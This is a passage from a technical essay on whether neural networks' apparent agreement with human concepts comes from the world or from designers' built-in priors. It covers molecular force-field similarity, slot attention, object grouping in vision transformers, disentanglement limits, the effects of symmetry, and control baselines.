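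The researchers gave the models the same structures, usually 50,000 at a time, and recorded each model's last hidden layer. For models that represent every atom separately, they averaged over the atoms. Their main measure of similarity, CKNNA, comes from Huh and colleagues' work on vision and language models. To compare two models, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each model, calculate how similar its representations of every two structures are, and subtract the average similarity.
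2. Keep only the pairs in which the second structure is among the 25 nearest neighbours of the first in both models.
3. Multiply the two models' similarity values for each of these pairs and add up the products.
4. Divide by the score the models would get if each were compared with itself (the square root of the product of the two self-scores).

Identical representations score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If every neighbour were equally similar, the score would be the fraction of neighbours that the models share.

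On crystals from the OMat24 dataset, models with smaller errors in predicted energy were more similar to the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The models had learned from two slightly different versions of density functional theory, so the researchers made the errors comparable by first subtracting the part of each energy that depends only on how many atoms of each element are present. Shared training data could explain some of the trend, because UMA and many other models had trained on OMat24, which would make them both more accurate on it and more alike. But the trend also appeared within single model families as the models grew larger, and some of these families used the same training data at every size.

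The most surprising agreement was between models that take atom positions and models that take text. The text is in a notation called SMILES, which contains no coordinates. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. The text models were still noticeably similar to the position models, especially the Orb family, and their similarity scores were higher than any Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models.

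Edamadaka and colleagues give a good reason for this. The molecules came from QM9, a collection of small molecules near their lowest-energy shapes. For such molecules, which atoms are bonded to which almost determines their positions, so the two inputs contain nearly the same information. The result shows that models can agree despite a large difference in input format, but not that they would agree on molecules that bend into many shapes.

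The general language models also resembled the chemistry models when they received SMILES text, but their representations were close to noise when they received lists of coordinates. Protein sequence models agreed with protein structure models almost twice as strongly as the best text and position models of small molecules agreed with each other. However, two of the protein models, ESM3 and ProstT5, were counted in both the sequence and structure groups, which could account for some of the agreement.

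### What symmetry does to the representations

The Orb models are the closest thing to a controlled test of symmetry in this collection. The conservative versions, which train with the rotation penalty, were very similar to models with built-in equivariance, such as MACE and EquiformerV2. The direct versions, which are nearly the same size and have the same choice of training data but no penalty, were much less similar. So a network without built-in symmetry can come to resemble symmetric networks if training pushes it towards the symmetry. The rotation penalty isn't the only difference, though, because the conservative versions also derive their forces from the energy.

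Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated each representation's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent variables it contains, as the pendulum experiment did from video. The intrinsic dimension was about 5 for QM9 and about 10 for OMat24, and it varied little between models. The researchers take this as a sign that the models share a compact description of matter.

Within that range, invariant representations had the lowest dimension and unconstrained ones had consistently higher values. Symmetry alone could produce some of this difference. An unconstrained representation can change when the molecule turns, and a rotation has three free angles, so orientation could add up to three dimensions that say nothing about chemistry. An invariant network discards them by design. Its compactness is then partly the designer's work, which matters because compact summaries are what the natural abstraction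 hypothesis predicts. (The equivariant group is harder to interpret, because the researchers' list of models counts the conservative Orb models as equivariant, although their symmetry comes from training.)

The researchers used the similarity scores to build a tree showing which models are most alike, with a method biologists use to reconstruct evolution. Models grouped first by training dataset, then by whether they respect rotation symmetry, then by architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on a different crystal dataset.

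This counts against a strong form of the circularity objection, that architecture explains most of the agreement. It doesn't show that the agreement comes from the world, because people also chose the datasets, and the tree suggests that two models agree partly because they were trained on the same examples.

### Agreement through shared failure

These results change when the models are tested on unfamiliar structures. Edamadaka and colleagues treated OMat24's crystals as familiar, since most of the position-based models had trained on them, and compared them with OMol25, a dataset of much larger and more varied molecules. Nearly all the models did badly on OMol25.

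They compared the models using information imbalance. For each structure, they found the nearest neighbour in one model and looked up that neighbour's rank in the structure's list of neighbours in another model. With 50,000 structures, an average rank of 500 gives a score of 2 × 500 / 50,000 = 0.02, which means that the first model contains nearly all the information in the second. Unrelated models would have an average rank of 25,000, which gives a score of 1. The researchers then repeated the calculation with the two models swapped.

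| | Familiar crystals | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | varies between models | poor for nearly all |
| Information in the representations | differs widely between weak models | nearly the same in most models |
| Similarity among nearest neighbours (CKNNA) | higher | lower |
| Similarity of the overall arrangement | lower | higher |
| What the most similar models share | training data | architecture |

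On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all models collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important chemical information. They agreed because they had all failed in much the same way. As an illustration, suppose that several networks register only how many atoms of each element a molecule contains. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so every network would represent them identically. The networks would agree perfectly about which molecules are alike, and all of them would miss the difference between a liquid that people drink and a gas. (The study doesn't establish what the collapsed representations actually contain.)

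A high similarity score is therefore evidence for a natural concept only if the models also do well on the inputs used to compute the score. This applies to some of the study's own evidence. On QM9's small molecules, the more accurate models were more similar to an Orb model, but MACE-OFF was accurate and still differed from the rest. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that MACE-OFF learned a solution that doesn't transfer well, and Orb does better than it on a broader set of molecules. However, MACE-OFF had trained on molecules, while most of the models it disagreed with had trained on crystals, so some of the agreement among those models could come from what they had all failed to learn about molecules.

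The last row of the table is the most important for the circularity objection. Which models were alike depended mostly on the data where the models had relevant data, and on the architecture where they didn't. A designer's choices therefore matter most for agreement on inputs far from the training data, where researchers who want to show that a concept is natural would particularly like to see it. The study included only one random baseline, not an untrained copy of each architecture, so it can't show how much of this agreement existed before training.

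### Atoms as given units

Every position-based model in these comparisons, including the unconstrained force fields, receives a list of atoms, much as Lemos and colleagues' network received a list of bodies. SMILES text also lists the atoms, usually without hydrogen, and protein sequences list the amino acids. The models' agreement therefore can't be evidence that other learners would find the concept of an atom.

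Chemists have excellent independent evidence for atoms, so it is sensible to give a network atoms as input. The models must still learn which arrangements of atoms resemble one another, and agreement about these resemblances is evidence of something they learned, at least where their predictions are accurate. Testing whether networks find units such as atoms on their own requires inputs that aren't already divided into units.

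## Networks given object slots and networks that group objects without them

A photograph is a grid of pixels, with nothing to mark where a mug ends and the table begins. Some networks have built-in slots for representing objects, while others have no layers designed for that purpose.

### What counts as an object

Work by the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others suggests that within months of birth, infants divide what they see into objects. Such an object is cohesive (its parts move together), bounded (it has edges) and persistent (it remains the same thing as it moves, even behind a screen). A mug qualifies because lifting the handle lifts the rest, but a wall doesn't. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025) notes that even the computer-vision definition closest to Spelke's includes walls, streets and fixed shelves. Spelke's definition doesn't depend on categories,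 so an infant can see a gadget as one object without knowing what it is.

Assuming that an image is made up of objects is a stronger assumption than shift symmetry, which assumes only that position does not matter. Shift symmetry leaves the choice of features to training, but assuming objects requires the network to summarise the image as a short list of separate things. It also requires grouping pixels, and colour is often not enough to determine which ones belong together. A zebra's black and white stripes belong to one object, while two touching white plates are separate objects. Yang and Yang (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, consider it practically impossible to define an object quantitatively in terms of pixels.

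### How slot attention works

Lemos and colleagues gave their solar-system network one point for each body. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, gave theirs empty containers, called slots, and left training to determine what goes into them. The method has six steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a list of features for each region and adds information about the region's position.
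2. The researchers choose the number of slots. Each slot starts with random contents drawn from the same bell curve.
3. The network scores how well each region matches each slot, and a function called a softmax divides the region among the slots.
4. Each slot takes a weighted average of the regions' features, and a small network uses this average to update the slot's contents.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run three times.
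6. A decoder draws a picture and a mask from each slot separately, and the masks determine how the pictures combine into one.

Training reduces the squared difference between the combined picture and the original, so it needs no labels. If m(i, j) is the score of region i with slot j, the softmax is

share of region i for slot j = exp(m(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(m(i, k)),

where the sum runs over all slots. Each region's shares add up to 1, so a slot can gain part of a region only if other slots lose it. Ordinary self-attention normalises over the regions instead, which would let every slot take the same region.

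A simplified example with four regions shows how the slots separate. Two regions are dark, with the feature −2, and two are bright, with the feature 2. Slot A starts at 0.5 and slot B at −0.1. The score is the product of feature and slot, and each slot's new value is its weighted average of the features.

| Round | Slot A's share of each bright region | Slot A afterwards | Slot B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
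| 1 | 77% | 1.07 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 1.95 | −1.95 |
| 3 | 99.96% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The slots started with a small random difference and now divide the picture almost completely between them. If both had started with the same value, each would have received half of every region, and they would never have separated.

The slots in this example have sorted the regions by brightness, so two bright objects would have ended up in the same slot. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that slot attention itself doesn't distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by location. The training task has to make it group by object.

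### What the slots fix and what training finds

The design gives the network separate slots with a common format and sets their maximum number. It also builds in a symmetry, in which reordering the slots' starting values reorders the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Any slot can therefore hold any object. Training determines where the boundaries between objects fall.

Locatello and colleagues tested the boundaries on three sets of computer-generated pictures. CLEVR6 shows up to six simple solids, Multi-dSprites shows flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes shows three blocks like those in Tetris. They scored the results, excluding the background, with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings of pixels by checking which pairs each puts together. Random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

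| Design | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE, an earlier object-based design | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet, an earlier object-based design | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Slots filled in a fixed order by a fully connected network | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The less structured comparison network, in the last row, also has slots, but they aren't interchangeable and don't compete for regions, so slots alone don't account for the high scores. Another comparison network kept the competition but simplified the matching and updating to roughly the rule in the four-region example. It scored 75.5 on CLEVR6, so the learned matching and updating contribute a good deal.

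Slots don't guarantee that the network will divide a picture into objects, however. In one of five training runs on Tetrominoes, the network divided the pictures into stripes, and the researchers excluded that run from the score. Colour also matters. The score was 69.4 on a version of Multi-dSprites with only white shapes on black, although a greyscale version of CLEVR6 caused no difficulty.

Agreement with people about object boundaries is evidence of learning, but it is rather weak evidence that objects are natural units, because of how the pictures were made. A computer program generated each CLEVR picture from a list of objects, each with a position, shape, material, colour and size. The slots therefore had the same form as the true description of the data, which researchers had written.

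### Slots on photographs

Yang and Yang trained more than 200 models from scratch, using slot attention and three other object-discovery designs. All four designs separated objects in simple synthetic scenes, but none did so reliably in real photographs. To find out why, the researchers measured properties such as how much the colour varies within an object, how irregular its outline is and how closely it resembles the background. They then altered the photographs to simplify these properties. They conclude that the designs' biases don't match the variety of real objects and recommend building in more explicit assumptions about objects.

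Later slot methods do better on photographs by starting from another network's features. *QASA* (2026) credits a method called DINOSAUR with reconstructing features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) says that current methods take their slots from the last layer of a pretrained vision transformer. Any grouping these methods find may therefore come partly from what the transformer learned without slots.

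Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that slots are no longer the best way to separate objects. They compared three slot methods with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on synthetic scenes with 3D-scanned objects and realistic backgrounds. The scenes came from MOVi-C, which has 3 to 10 objects per scene, and MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23. The table gives the mean best overlap, which is the area each true object shares with its best-fitting mask, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over all objects.

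| Method | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 73.5 | 69.7 |

The gap is smaller on the adjusted Rand index, where fine-tuned DINOSAUR scored 73.3 on MOVi-C and SAM scored 79.7. The slot methods therefore often group the right pixels but draw poor outlines.

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that researchers have largely achieved the goal of isolating objects. That may be right as engineering, but it provides little evidence about natural abstractions. HQES learned from 151,000 pictures with outlined objects, and SAM learned from 11 million. A network trained on examples of where people draw boundaries is meant to agree with people about boundaries.

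### Factors that unlabelled pictures cannot determine

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied networks meant to recover the separate factors behind a picture, such as an object's size and colour. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation. They proved that, without biases in both the method and the data, no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data.

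Bell curves give the simplest example. Suppose each picture shows one disc. Its size z₁ and brightness z₂, measured relative to their averages, are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. Rotating these two numbers by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new number has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For rotated bell curves, this means that u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same distribution as size and brightness. But each mixes the two human factors. A disc with size 1 and brightness 1 has u = (0, 1.41). Increasing only its size to 2 changes both numbers, giving u = (0.71, 2.12).

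Two programs can produce the same pictures equally often even if one samples size and brightness directly and the other samples u₁ and u₂ and calculates size and brightness from them. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them. If its representation separates size from brightness, it mixes u₁ and u₂, and vice versa.

The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with smooth enough distributions, not only bell curves. If the factors are evenly distributed, one can convert each to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back. More data gives a more precise estimate of the distribution of pictures, but it can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both imply the same distribution. Wentworth's reply that data swamps the prior therefore fails here.

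Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the strength of the method's main constraint seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. If someone trains 50 networks and presents the one whose factors look most human, part of the match with human concepts comes from that person's choice.

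The theorem doesn't make human factors arbitrary. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally favour the true factors. The theorem also concerns separate pictures. In a video of a disc that grows at constant brightness, size is the only human factor that changes, which provides a basis for learning size rather than u₁.

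Anyone who claims that a network found human factors by itself therefore needs to identify the bias that selected them. The pendulum experiment by Chen, Huang and colleagues fits the theorem well, because their program found the right number of variables, which remixing the variables doesn't change, but not the angles that people use. The theorem doesn't directly apply to grouping pixels into objects, but the same question about bias arises there.

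### Grouping in transformers without slots

Vision transformers have no slots, but some appear to group patches by object. An early sign came from DINO, a 2021 method that trains a "student" network without labels. The student receives one crop of a photograph and learns to match a "teacher" network's output for another crop. Singal (2026) notes in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the attention maps of DINO and its successors, which show how much weight the network gives each patch, reveal object boundaries.

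In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They ran a transformer on photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and recorded its internal representation of each patch. Then, without changing the transformer's weights, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from two patches' representations whether both belong to the same object.

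The best probe for whether two patches belong to the same object multiplies their representations, because a weighted sum can't capture this relation. Suppose a transformer marks patches of one object with 1 and patches of another with −1. The product is 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 otherwise. The sum is 2 or −2 for patches of the same object and 0 otherwise, so no single cut-off separates the two cases.

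Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The table shows each transformer's best layer.

| Transformer | Training objective | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | match different views of the same photograph | 90.2% |
| ViT-Large | predict human labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | match photographs with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

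MAE did little better than always answering "different", and slightly worse than the 77.2% scored by a rule with a single threshold on the distance between patch embeddings. Singal confirmed MAE's weakness by measuring how often the probe gives a same-object pair a higher score than a different-object pair. This was 85% for CLIP and 54% for MAE, while random scoring would give 50%.

All four networks are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the grouping. However, Li and colleagues did not test an untrained network as a baseline, and the four differ in their training data as well as their objectives.

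The network seems to use the grouping. When the researchers took the part of each patch's representation that the probe uses and shuffled it across patches, a linear readout's score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the DINO training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675. They don't claim to have shown that grouping causes better performance.

The result still depends on people's outlines, because the probe learned from them. It shows that the transformer contains the information needed to divide pictures into objects as people do. A probe trained to divide pictures another way, such as by material or by distance from the camera, might also succeed.

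### How closely the grouping matches human objects

People can tell two identical cars apart, so Li and colleagues gave DINOv2 a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers separated the individual cars. Later layers increasingly treated all the cars as the same object, grouping them by category.

Singal found other differences from human objects. For patches of the same object, the probe answered correctly 97.5% of the time if the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time if it covered more than 64. The main reason is distance. In DINOv3, for objects of the largest size, the probability of a "same" answer fell from 0.74 for patches less than three patches apart to 0.50 at 22 patches or more. The decline roughly follows

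P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls and c is the level at which it settles. On a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 and c about 0.43.

Some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. That doesn't explain the level c, which Singal links to category. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. For a simple rule based on the similarity of the patches' features, the gap was only 5 to 6 points.

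The network also groups a mug's handle with the mug, and hiding part of an object makes no difference once the analysis accounts for size. So it has something like Spelke's cohesion over short distances, but it confuses similar individuals and binds large objects weakly. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and the exact rate of decline depends on the probe. Because the images were still photographs, the results can't show whether the network treats an object as the same thing when it moves.

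### One object in the middle of the photograph

DINO learns by matching crops of the same photograph, and people usually photograph one thing at a time. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) describes how this affects contrastive learning, a related method that trains a network to represent crops of the same photograph similarly and crops of different photographs differently. Two crops of a typical ImageNet photograph show parts of the same object, so matching them trains the network to group those parts together. In a photograph of a whole room, one crop may show a couch and the other a refrigerator, and matching them would train the network to represent the two objects similarly.

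Suppose a room has four objects and each crop shows one of them at random. The two crops then show different objects three times out of four, so the same training objective used on ImageNet no longer favours grouping by object. On ImageNet, the photographer's framing supplies the information about which parts belong together, without any labels.

Purushwalkam and Gupta found that contrastive methods benefit from photographs centred on one object. They also measured invariance to several changes. MoCo v2, a contrastive network, was more invariant than a network trained on labels when objects were partly hidden (84.2% against 80.9%), but less invariant when the viewpoint changed (85.2% against 89.5%). This pattern is expected, because cropping images during training imitates hiding part of an object but never shows its other side.

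*Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that training on crops around objects works better than training on crops of whole scenes. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) found that steering crops towards objects also helps on photographs with several objects, even when the network itself locates the objects. This suggests that a person doesn't always need to choose the crops.

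However, centred photographs alone don't produce grouping, since MAE was also trained on ImageNet and showed almost none. Filling in a hidden patch, as MAE does, depends mostly on nearby colours and textures, whereas DINO's objective depends on what two crops have in common. Training with labels is similar to DINO's training in this respect, because every crop of a photograph keeps the same label. The grouping therefore most likely comes from combining centred photographs with an objective that treats different parts of a photograph alike.

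### Video from a child's head

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes networks trained without labels on 150 to 200 hours of head-mounted camera video from individual children aged 6 to 32 months. Nobody composed the scenes as photographs. The networks learned features that could be used to classify everyday categories accurately, including new examples of a category.

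*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) compared networks trained on headcam video with an untrained network and one trained on ImageNet with DINO. The headcam networks did far better than the untrained one and reached a significant fraction of the ImageNet network's performance, but their representations were more global and more sensitive to the background than the ImageNet network's. This is consistent with ImageNet's centred photographs helping a network separate objects from their surroundings, although the headcam video was also noisier and less varied.

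Part of that shortfall may come from treating the video as a collection of still pictures. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, found that models trained on video learned more accurate and more robust object representations than models trained on still images from the same recordings. None of these results tests grouping directly. Researchers could do that by training one copy of a transformer on headcam video and another on ImageNet, then applying the same-object probe to both. Even headcam video has some human framing, since children turn towards things that interest them and hold them close.

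Motion is a more direct way to find Spelke's objects. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (2022) introduced EISEN, a network that learns from video which parts of a scene move together and then finds objects in still pictures. Most objects move only when something else moves them, so EISEN also has to separate the motion of an arm from that of the object it is holding. EISEN detected objects in footage of a robot arm without labels, whereas two standard segmentation designs largely failed to learn them without detailed human labels.

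EISEN's designers took grouping by common motion from psychology, so the network's agreement with infants is partly built in. But the parts of a solid object move together whether or not anyone is looking for objects, and any learner that predicts video could use this regularity. Common motion is therefore a better candidate for a natural basis of the concept of an object than photographers' habit of centring their subjects.

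## What the cases share, where they differ, and which controls tell them apart

As with grouping by common motion, people chose much of the structure in the six cases, and it also fits the world to some degree. The table lists what designers built in, what agreement researchers reported, how an untrained or less structured network performed, and what the built-in structure leaves unexplained.

| Case | Built in | Reported agreement | Untrained or less structured network | What remains |
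|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | Convolution, pooling, nonlinear steps | Features predict brain activity | Kazemian and colleagues' untrained networks came close to a trained AlexNet in early visual areas | The gain from training in late areas |
| Image classifiers | Convolution | Human categories, local filters, tolerance to shifts | Nguyen and colleagues' pixel transformers slightly beat patch transformers; Bachmann and colleagues' fully connected networks stayed behind on ImageNet | Categories that a network can learn without locality, given human labels |
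| Image generators | Locality and shift symmetry | Networks use nearby pixels, as the statistics of photographs favour | Lukoianov and colleagues' diffusion transformer used similar neighbourhoods | Locality that comes from the pictures |
| Gravitation | Bodies, forces between pairs, two of Newton's laws of motion | Newton's law of gravitation | Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits but not forces | The inverse square and the product of the masses |
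| Molecules and proteins | Atoms or amino acids; in some models, rotation symmetry | Different models represent matter alike | Orb models trained with a rotation penalty resembled models with the symmetry built in | Which arrangements of atoms are alike, where predictions are accurate |
| Objects | Interchangeable slots | Objects as people outline them | Li and colleagues could read object grouping from DINOv2, which has no slots | Grouping over short distances |

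Only the rows on the visual cortex, classifiers and objects compare networks with people or animals. The gravitation row compares a network with a formula that people found. The rows on generators and molecules mostly compare networks with one another or with their training data, so they are only indirectly relevant to human concepts.

The less structured networks in the fourth column that did well had often received the missing structure in another way, such as through the Orb models' penalty or the matching of views in DINOv2's training. Networks without a built-in prior have therefore usually still had help from their designers.

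### Physical laws, regularities in data and human units

Some of the built-in symmetries are symmetries of physical law. A molecule in empty space has the same energy whichever way it points, and the pull between two planets doesn't depend on where the pair is. A nonhuman learner would find these symmetries too if it measured the same quantities. They hold less well for photographs. Rotational symmetry is exact for the molecule but fails for street scenes, because gravity gives them an up and a down.

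Locality is a statistical regularity that reflects facts about a data source, such as the sharp edges in Ingrosso and Goldt's pictures. It may fail for another source, such as Lukoianov and colleagues' photographs with an added W.

People choose the units a network works with, such as a point for each planet, a list of atoms, a slot for each object or a noun to label each photograph. These choices determine what the network's concepts can be about.

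The tendency of objects to appear in the centre of ImageNet pictures is a borderline case. It is a statistical regularity of the dataset, but it comes from how photographers framed their pictures. One way to classify such a regularity is to check whether it also holds in pictures that nobody composed, such as video from an unattended camera.

The circularity objection is strongest for human choices of unit, because a network that is given its units can't provide evidence that others would find them. It is weakest for physical symmetries. Its strength for statistical regularities depends on how far they hold beyond the chosen dataset.

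### The cost of a wrong symmetry

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply, following Bronstein and colleagues, that designers copied these priors from the world. If so, building in a symmetry that the world lacks should make a network less accurate.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, work out how much less accurate. Let x be an input that occurs in the data and g a transformation in the network's symmetry group. The symmetry can then be:

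- correct for x and g, if gx also occurs and the right answer changes as the symmetry requires (a 0 turned upside down is still a 0);
- incorrect, if gx also occurs but the right answer changes in some other way (a 6 turned upside down is a 9);
- extrinsic, if gx never occurs (a 4 turned upside down is not a digit).

An incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error that training cannot reduce. An invariant network gives an input and all its transformed copies the same answer, so at best it picks the answer that is right most often and gets the rest wrong. If 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the digits, and each is exactly the other turned upside down, a network invariant to that rotation must misclassify at least half of the 6s and 9s, or 10% of all digits.

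Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror reflections. The table shows the percentage of digits that this network and an ordinary convolutional network classified correctly.

| Digits | Ordinary network | Invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| All ten | 96.6 | 92.5 |

The invariant network did slightly better than the predicted limit of 90%, probably because an upside-down 9 doesn't look exactly like a 6 in every font. It also did better than the ordinary network on 8s, which look the same upside down. On handwritten digits, its accuracy on 2s was 91.8%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary network, because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

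These results support the defender's reply. Data can expose a wrong symmetry, and a designer who checks accuracy will drop it.

### Symmetries that help without being true

The opposing argument is that designers keep whatever symmetries work on tasks and data that people chose. Treating 6 and 9 alike is a mistake only because people use the two shapes for different numbers. If the task were to estimate how much ink each digit takes, the same symmetry would be correct. Accuracy therefore measures how well a symmetry suits the task people chose.

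Selecting networks by accuracy also fails to rule out many symmetries that don't fit the data. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) gave networks pairs of pictures of three toy ducks. In the second picture, all the ducks had turned by the same multiple of 45 degrees, and the network had to name the angle. When the ducks are viewed from directly above, turning them is the same as turning the picture. This isn't true when they are viewed from an oblique angle, because turning the picture also tilts the table, and the table is never tilted in the data.

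The networks with built-in rotation symmetry still outperformed ordinary convolutional networks on the oblique pictures, especially when they had few training examples. They also did better under most of the other distortions tested. Training an ordinary network on rotated copies worked nearly as well, although those copies were equally unrealistic.

The exception was a version that made the symmetry incorrect. If the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, the right answer became the opposite angle. Turning the whole scene can swap the two ducks' positions, so an invariant network can't know which answer applies. For turns of 0 and 180 degrees, the opposite angle is the same angle, so the network can still be right. For the other six, it can be right only half the time. Its best possible accuracy is

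2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 1/2 = 62.5%,

and the ordinary network did better than that.

An extrinsic symmetry can also hurt performance. In another experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A network built to respect mirror reflection could tell left from right only by learning the shades. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

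So selecting for accuracy removes symmetries that contradict the labels but keeps some that only make learning easier. Cohen and Welling got better results on upright photographs by building in quarter-turns, which fits this pattern.

The defender has the stronger argument on rotation symmetry in molecules, because people confirmed that symmetry with measurements that didn't involve neural networks. The opposing argument is stronger for slots and hand-picked bodies. Even for molecules, a network with the symmetry built in adds no new evidence for it, and treating the network as evidence would count the physicists' earlier evidence twice.

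### Human perception has fewer symmetries

Built-in symmetries can bring a network closer to human concepts, but they can also make it more symmetric than those concepts, because many architectures are more symmetric than human perception. The circularity objection is based only on the first effect.

People usually take longer to compare two shapes the further one is turned from the other. *Strengthening spatial reasoning*, a paper on how people improve at such tasks, credits this finding to Shepard and Metzler, who took it as a sign that people rotate one of the shapes in their minds. *How embodied is cognition?* reports the same pattern for letters and pictures of hands, with the slowest responses at 180 degrees, but responses at 60 degrees were not reliably slower than those to upright items. People seem to need almost no extra effort for small tilts, but more for large ones.

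Tolerance also varies with what people are looking at. *Investigating the Time Course of Part-Based and Holistic Processing in Face Perception* describes an experiment by Yin in which turning pictures upside down made people much worse at recognising faces but had little effect for houses and aeroplanes. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* reports that people generally do about 20% worse with inverted faces than with upright ones.

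People are worse at distinguishing an ordinary face from the same face with inverted eyes and mouth when both are upside down. This is the Thatcher effect, which Rajesh and colleagues included in their list of properties. A network f with built-in invariance to half-turns can't show it. If x is the ordinary face, y is the altered face, and g is a half-turn, then f(gx) = f(x) and f(gy) = f(y), so the network distinguishes the two faces exactly as well upside down as upright.

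Exact symmetry can't capture a limited tolerance either. Suppose a network's output stays the same when any picture turns by 45 degrees:

f(Rx) = f(x) for every x.

Suppose a network f is built to give the same answer when a picture x is turned by 45 degrees, so f(Rx) = f(x). This must also hold for the picture that has already been turned, so f(RRx) = f(Rx) = f(x). After four turns the picture is upside down, and the network gives 6 and 9 the same answer. Turns of 10 degrees lead to the same result after 18 steps. A person who accepts a slightly tilted 6 but not an upside-down one has a concept that no built-in rotation symmetry can represent. A network could learn it, because a learned symmetry can hold approximately for small turns and fail for large ones.

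People mostly see faces upright, which may be why they recognize upright faces better than inverted ones. A less structured network trained on upright faces might develop the same asymmetry. Building in a symmetry that treats both orientations alike would then prevent a match with people that the data alone would have produced.

### How shifted copies inflate a similarity score

A built-in symmetry can produce a perfect score by itself. For example, a researcher could place one picture of a cat and one of a mug at three positions each. The six images make 15 pairs, of which 6 show the same object twice and 9 show different objects. The researcher could then ask people whether each pair shows the same object, and record 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".

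Any shift-invariant network, even one with random weights, gives the same output for all three cat images and the same output for all three mug images. The 6 same-object pairs therefore have distance 0, and the 9 cat-mug pairs all have the same distance. Unless that distance is also 0, the correlation between the network's distances and the human answers is exactly 1.

If we keep only one image of each object, a single pair is left, and the correlation is undefined because it requires at least two different values in each list. The perfect score contained no information about whether the network has the concept of a cat or a mug.

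With more objects, the shifted copies can hide actual disagreement. Add a dog, again at three positions, and ask people how different the objects in each pair are. The nine images make 36 pairs. The numbers here are invented:

| Objects in the pair | Number of pairs | Human rating | Network distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same object | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and dog | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat and mug | 9 | 2 | 1 |
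| Dog and mug | 9 | 2 | 2 |

In the network, the cat is more similar to the mug than to the dog. Across all 36 pairs, the network's similarities still correlate with people's at 0.64. With one image per object, only three pairs remain, and the correlation is −0.5.

Most working networks are only approximately shift-invariant, so the same-object distances would be small instead of zero. The score would still be too high if these distances were much smaller than the others.

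The remedy is to score only the differences that the symmetry does not determine, by keeping one copy of each object or by leaving out pairs that the symmetry relates. In the gravitation case, the symmetries determined everything except one function, so researchers can score that function alone.

This control removes what the architecture guarantees, but not what it only makes likely. Random convolutional features carry much information about which pictures are alike, so a network can score well on the remaining pairs without learning anything.

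### Subtracting the untrained score

If an untrained network scores almost as high as the trained one, a match was likely whether or not the concept is natural, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

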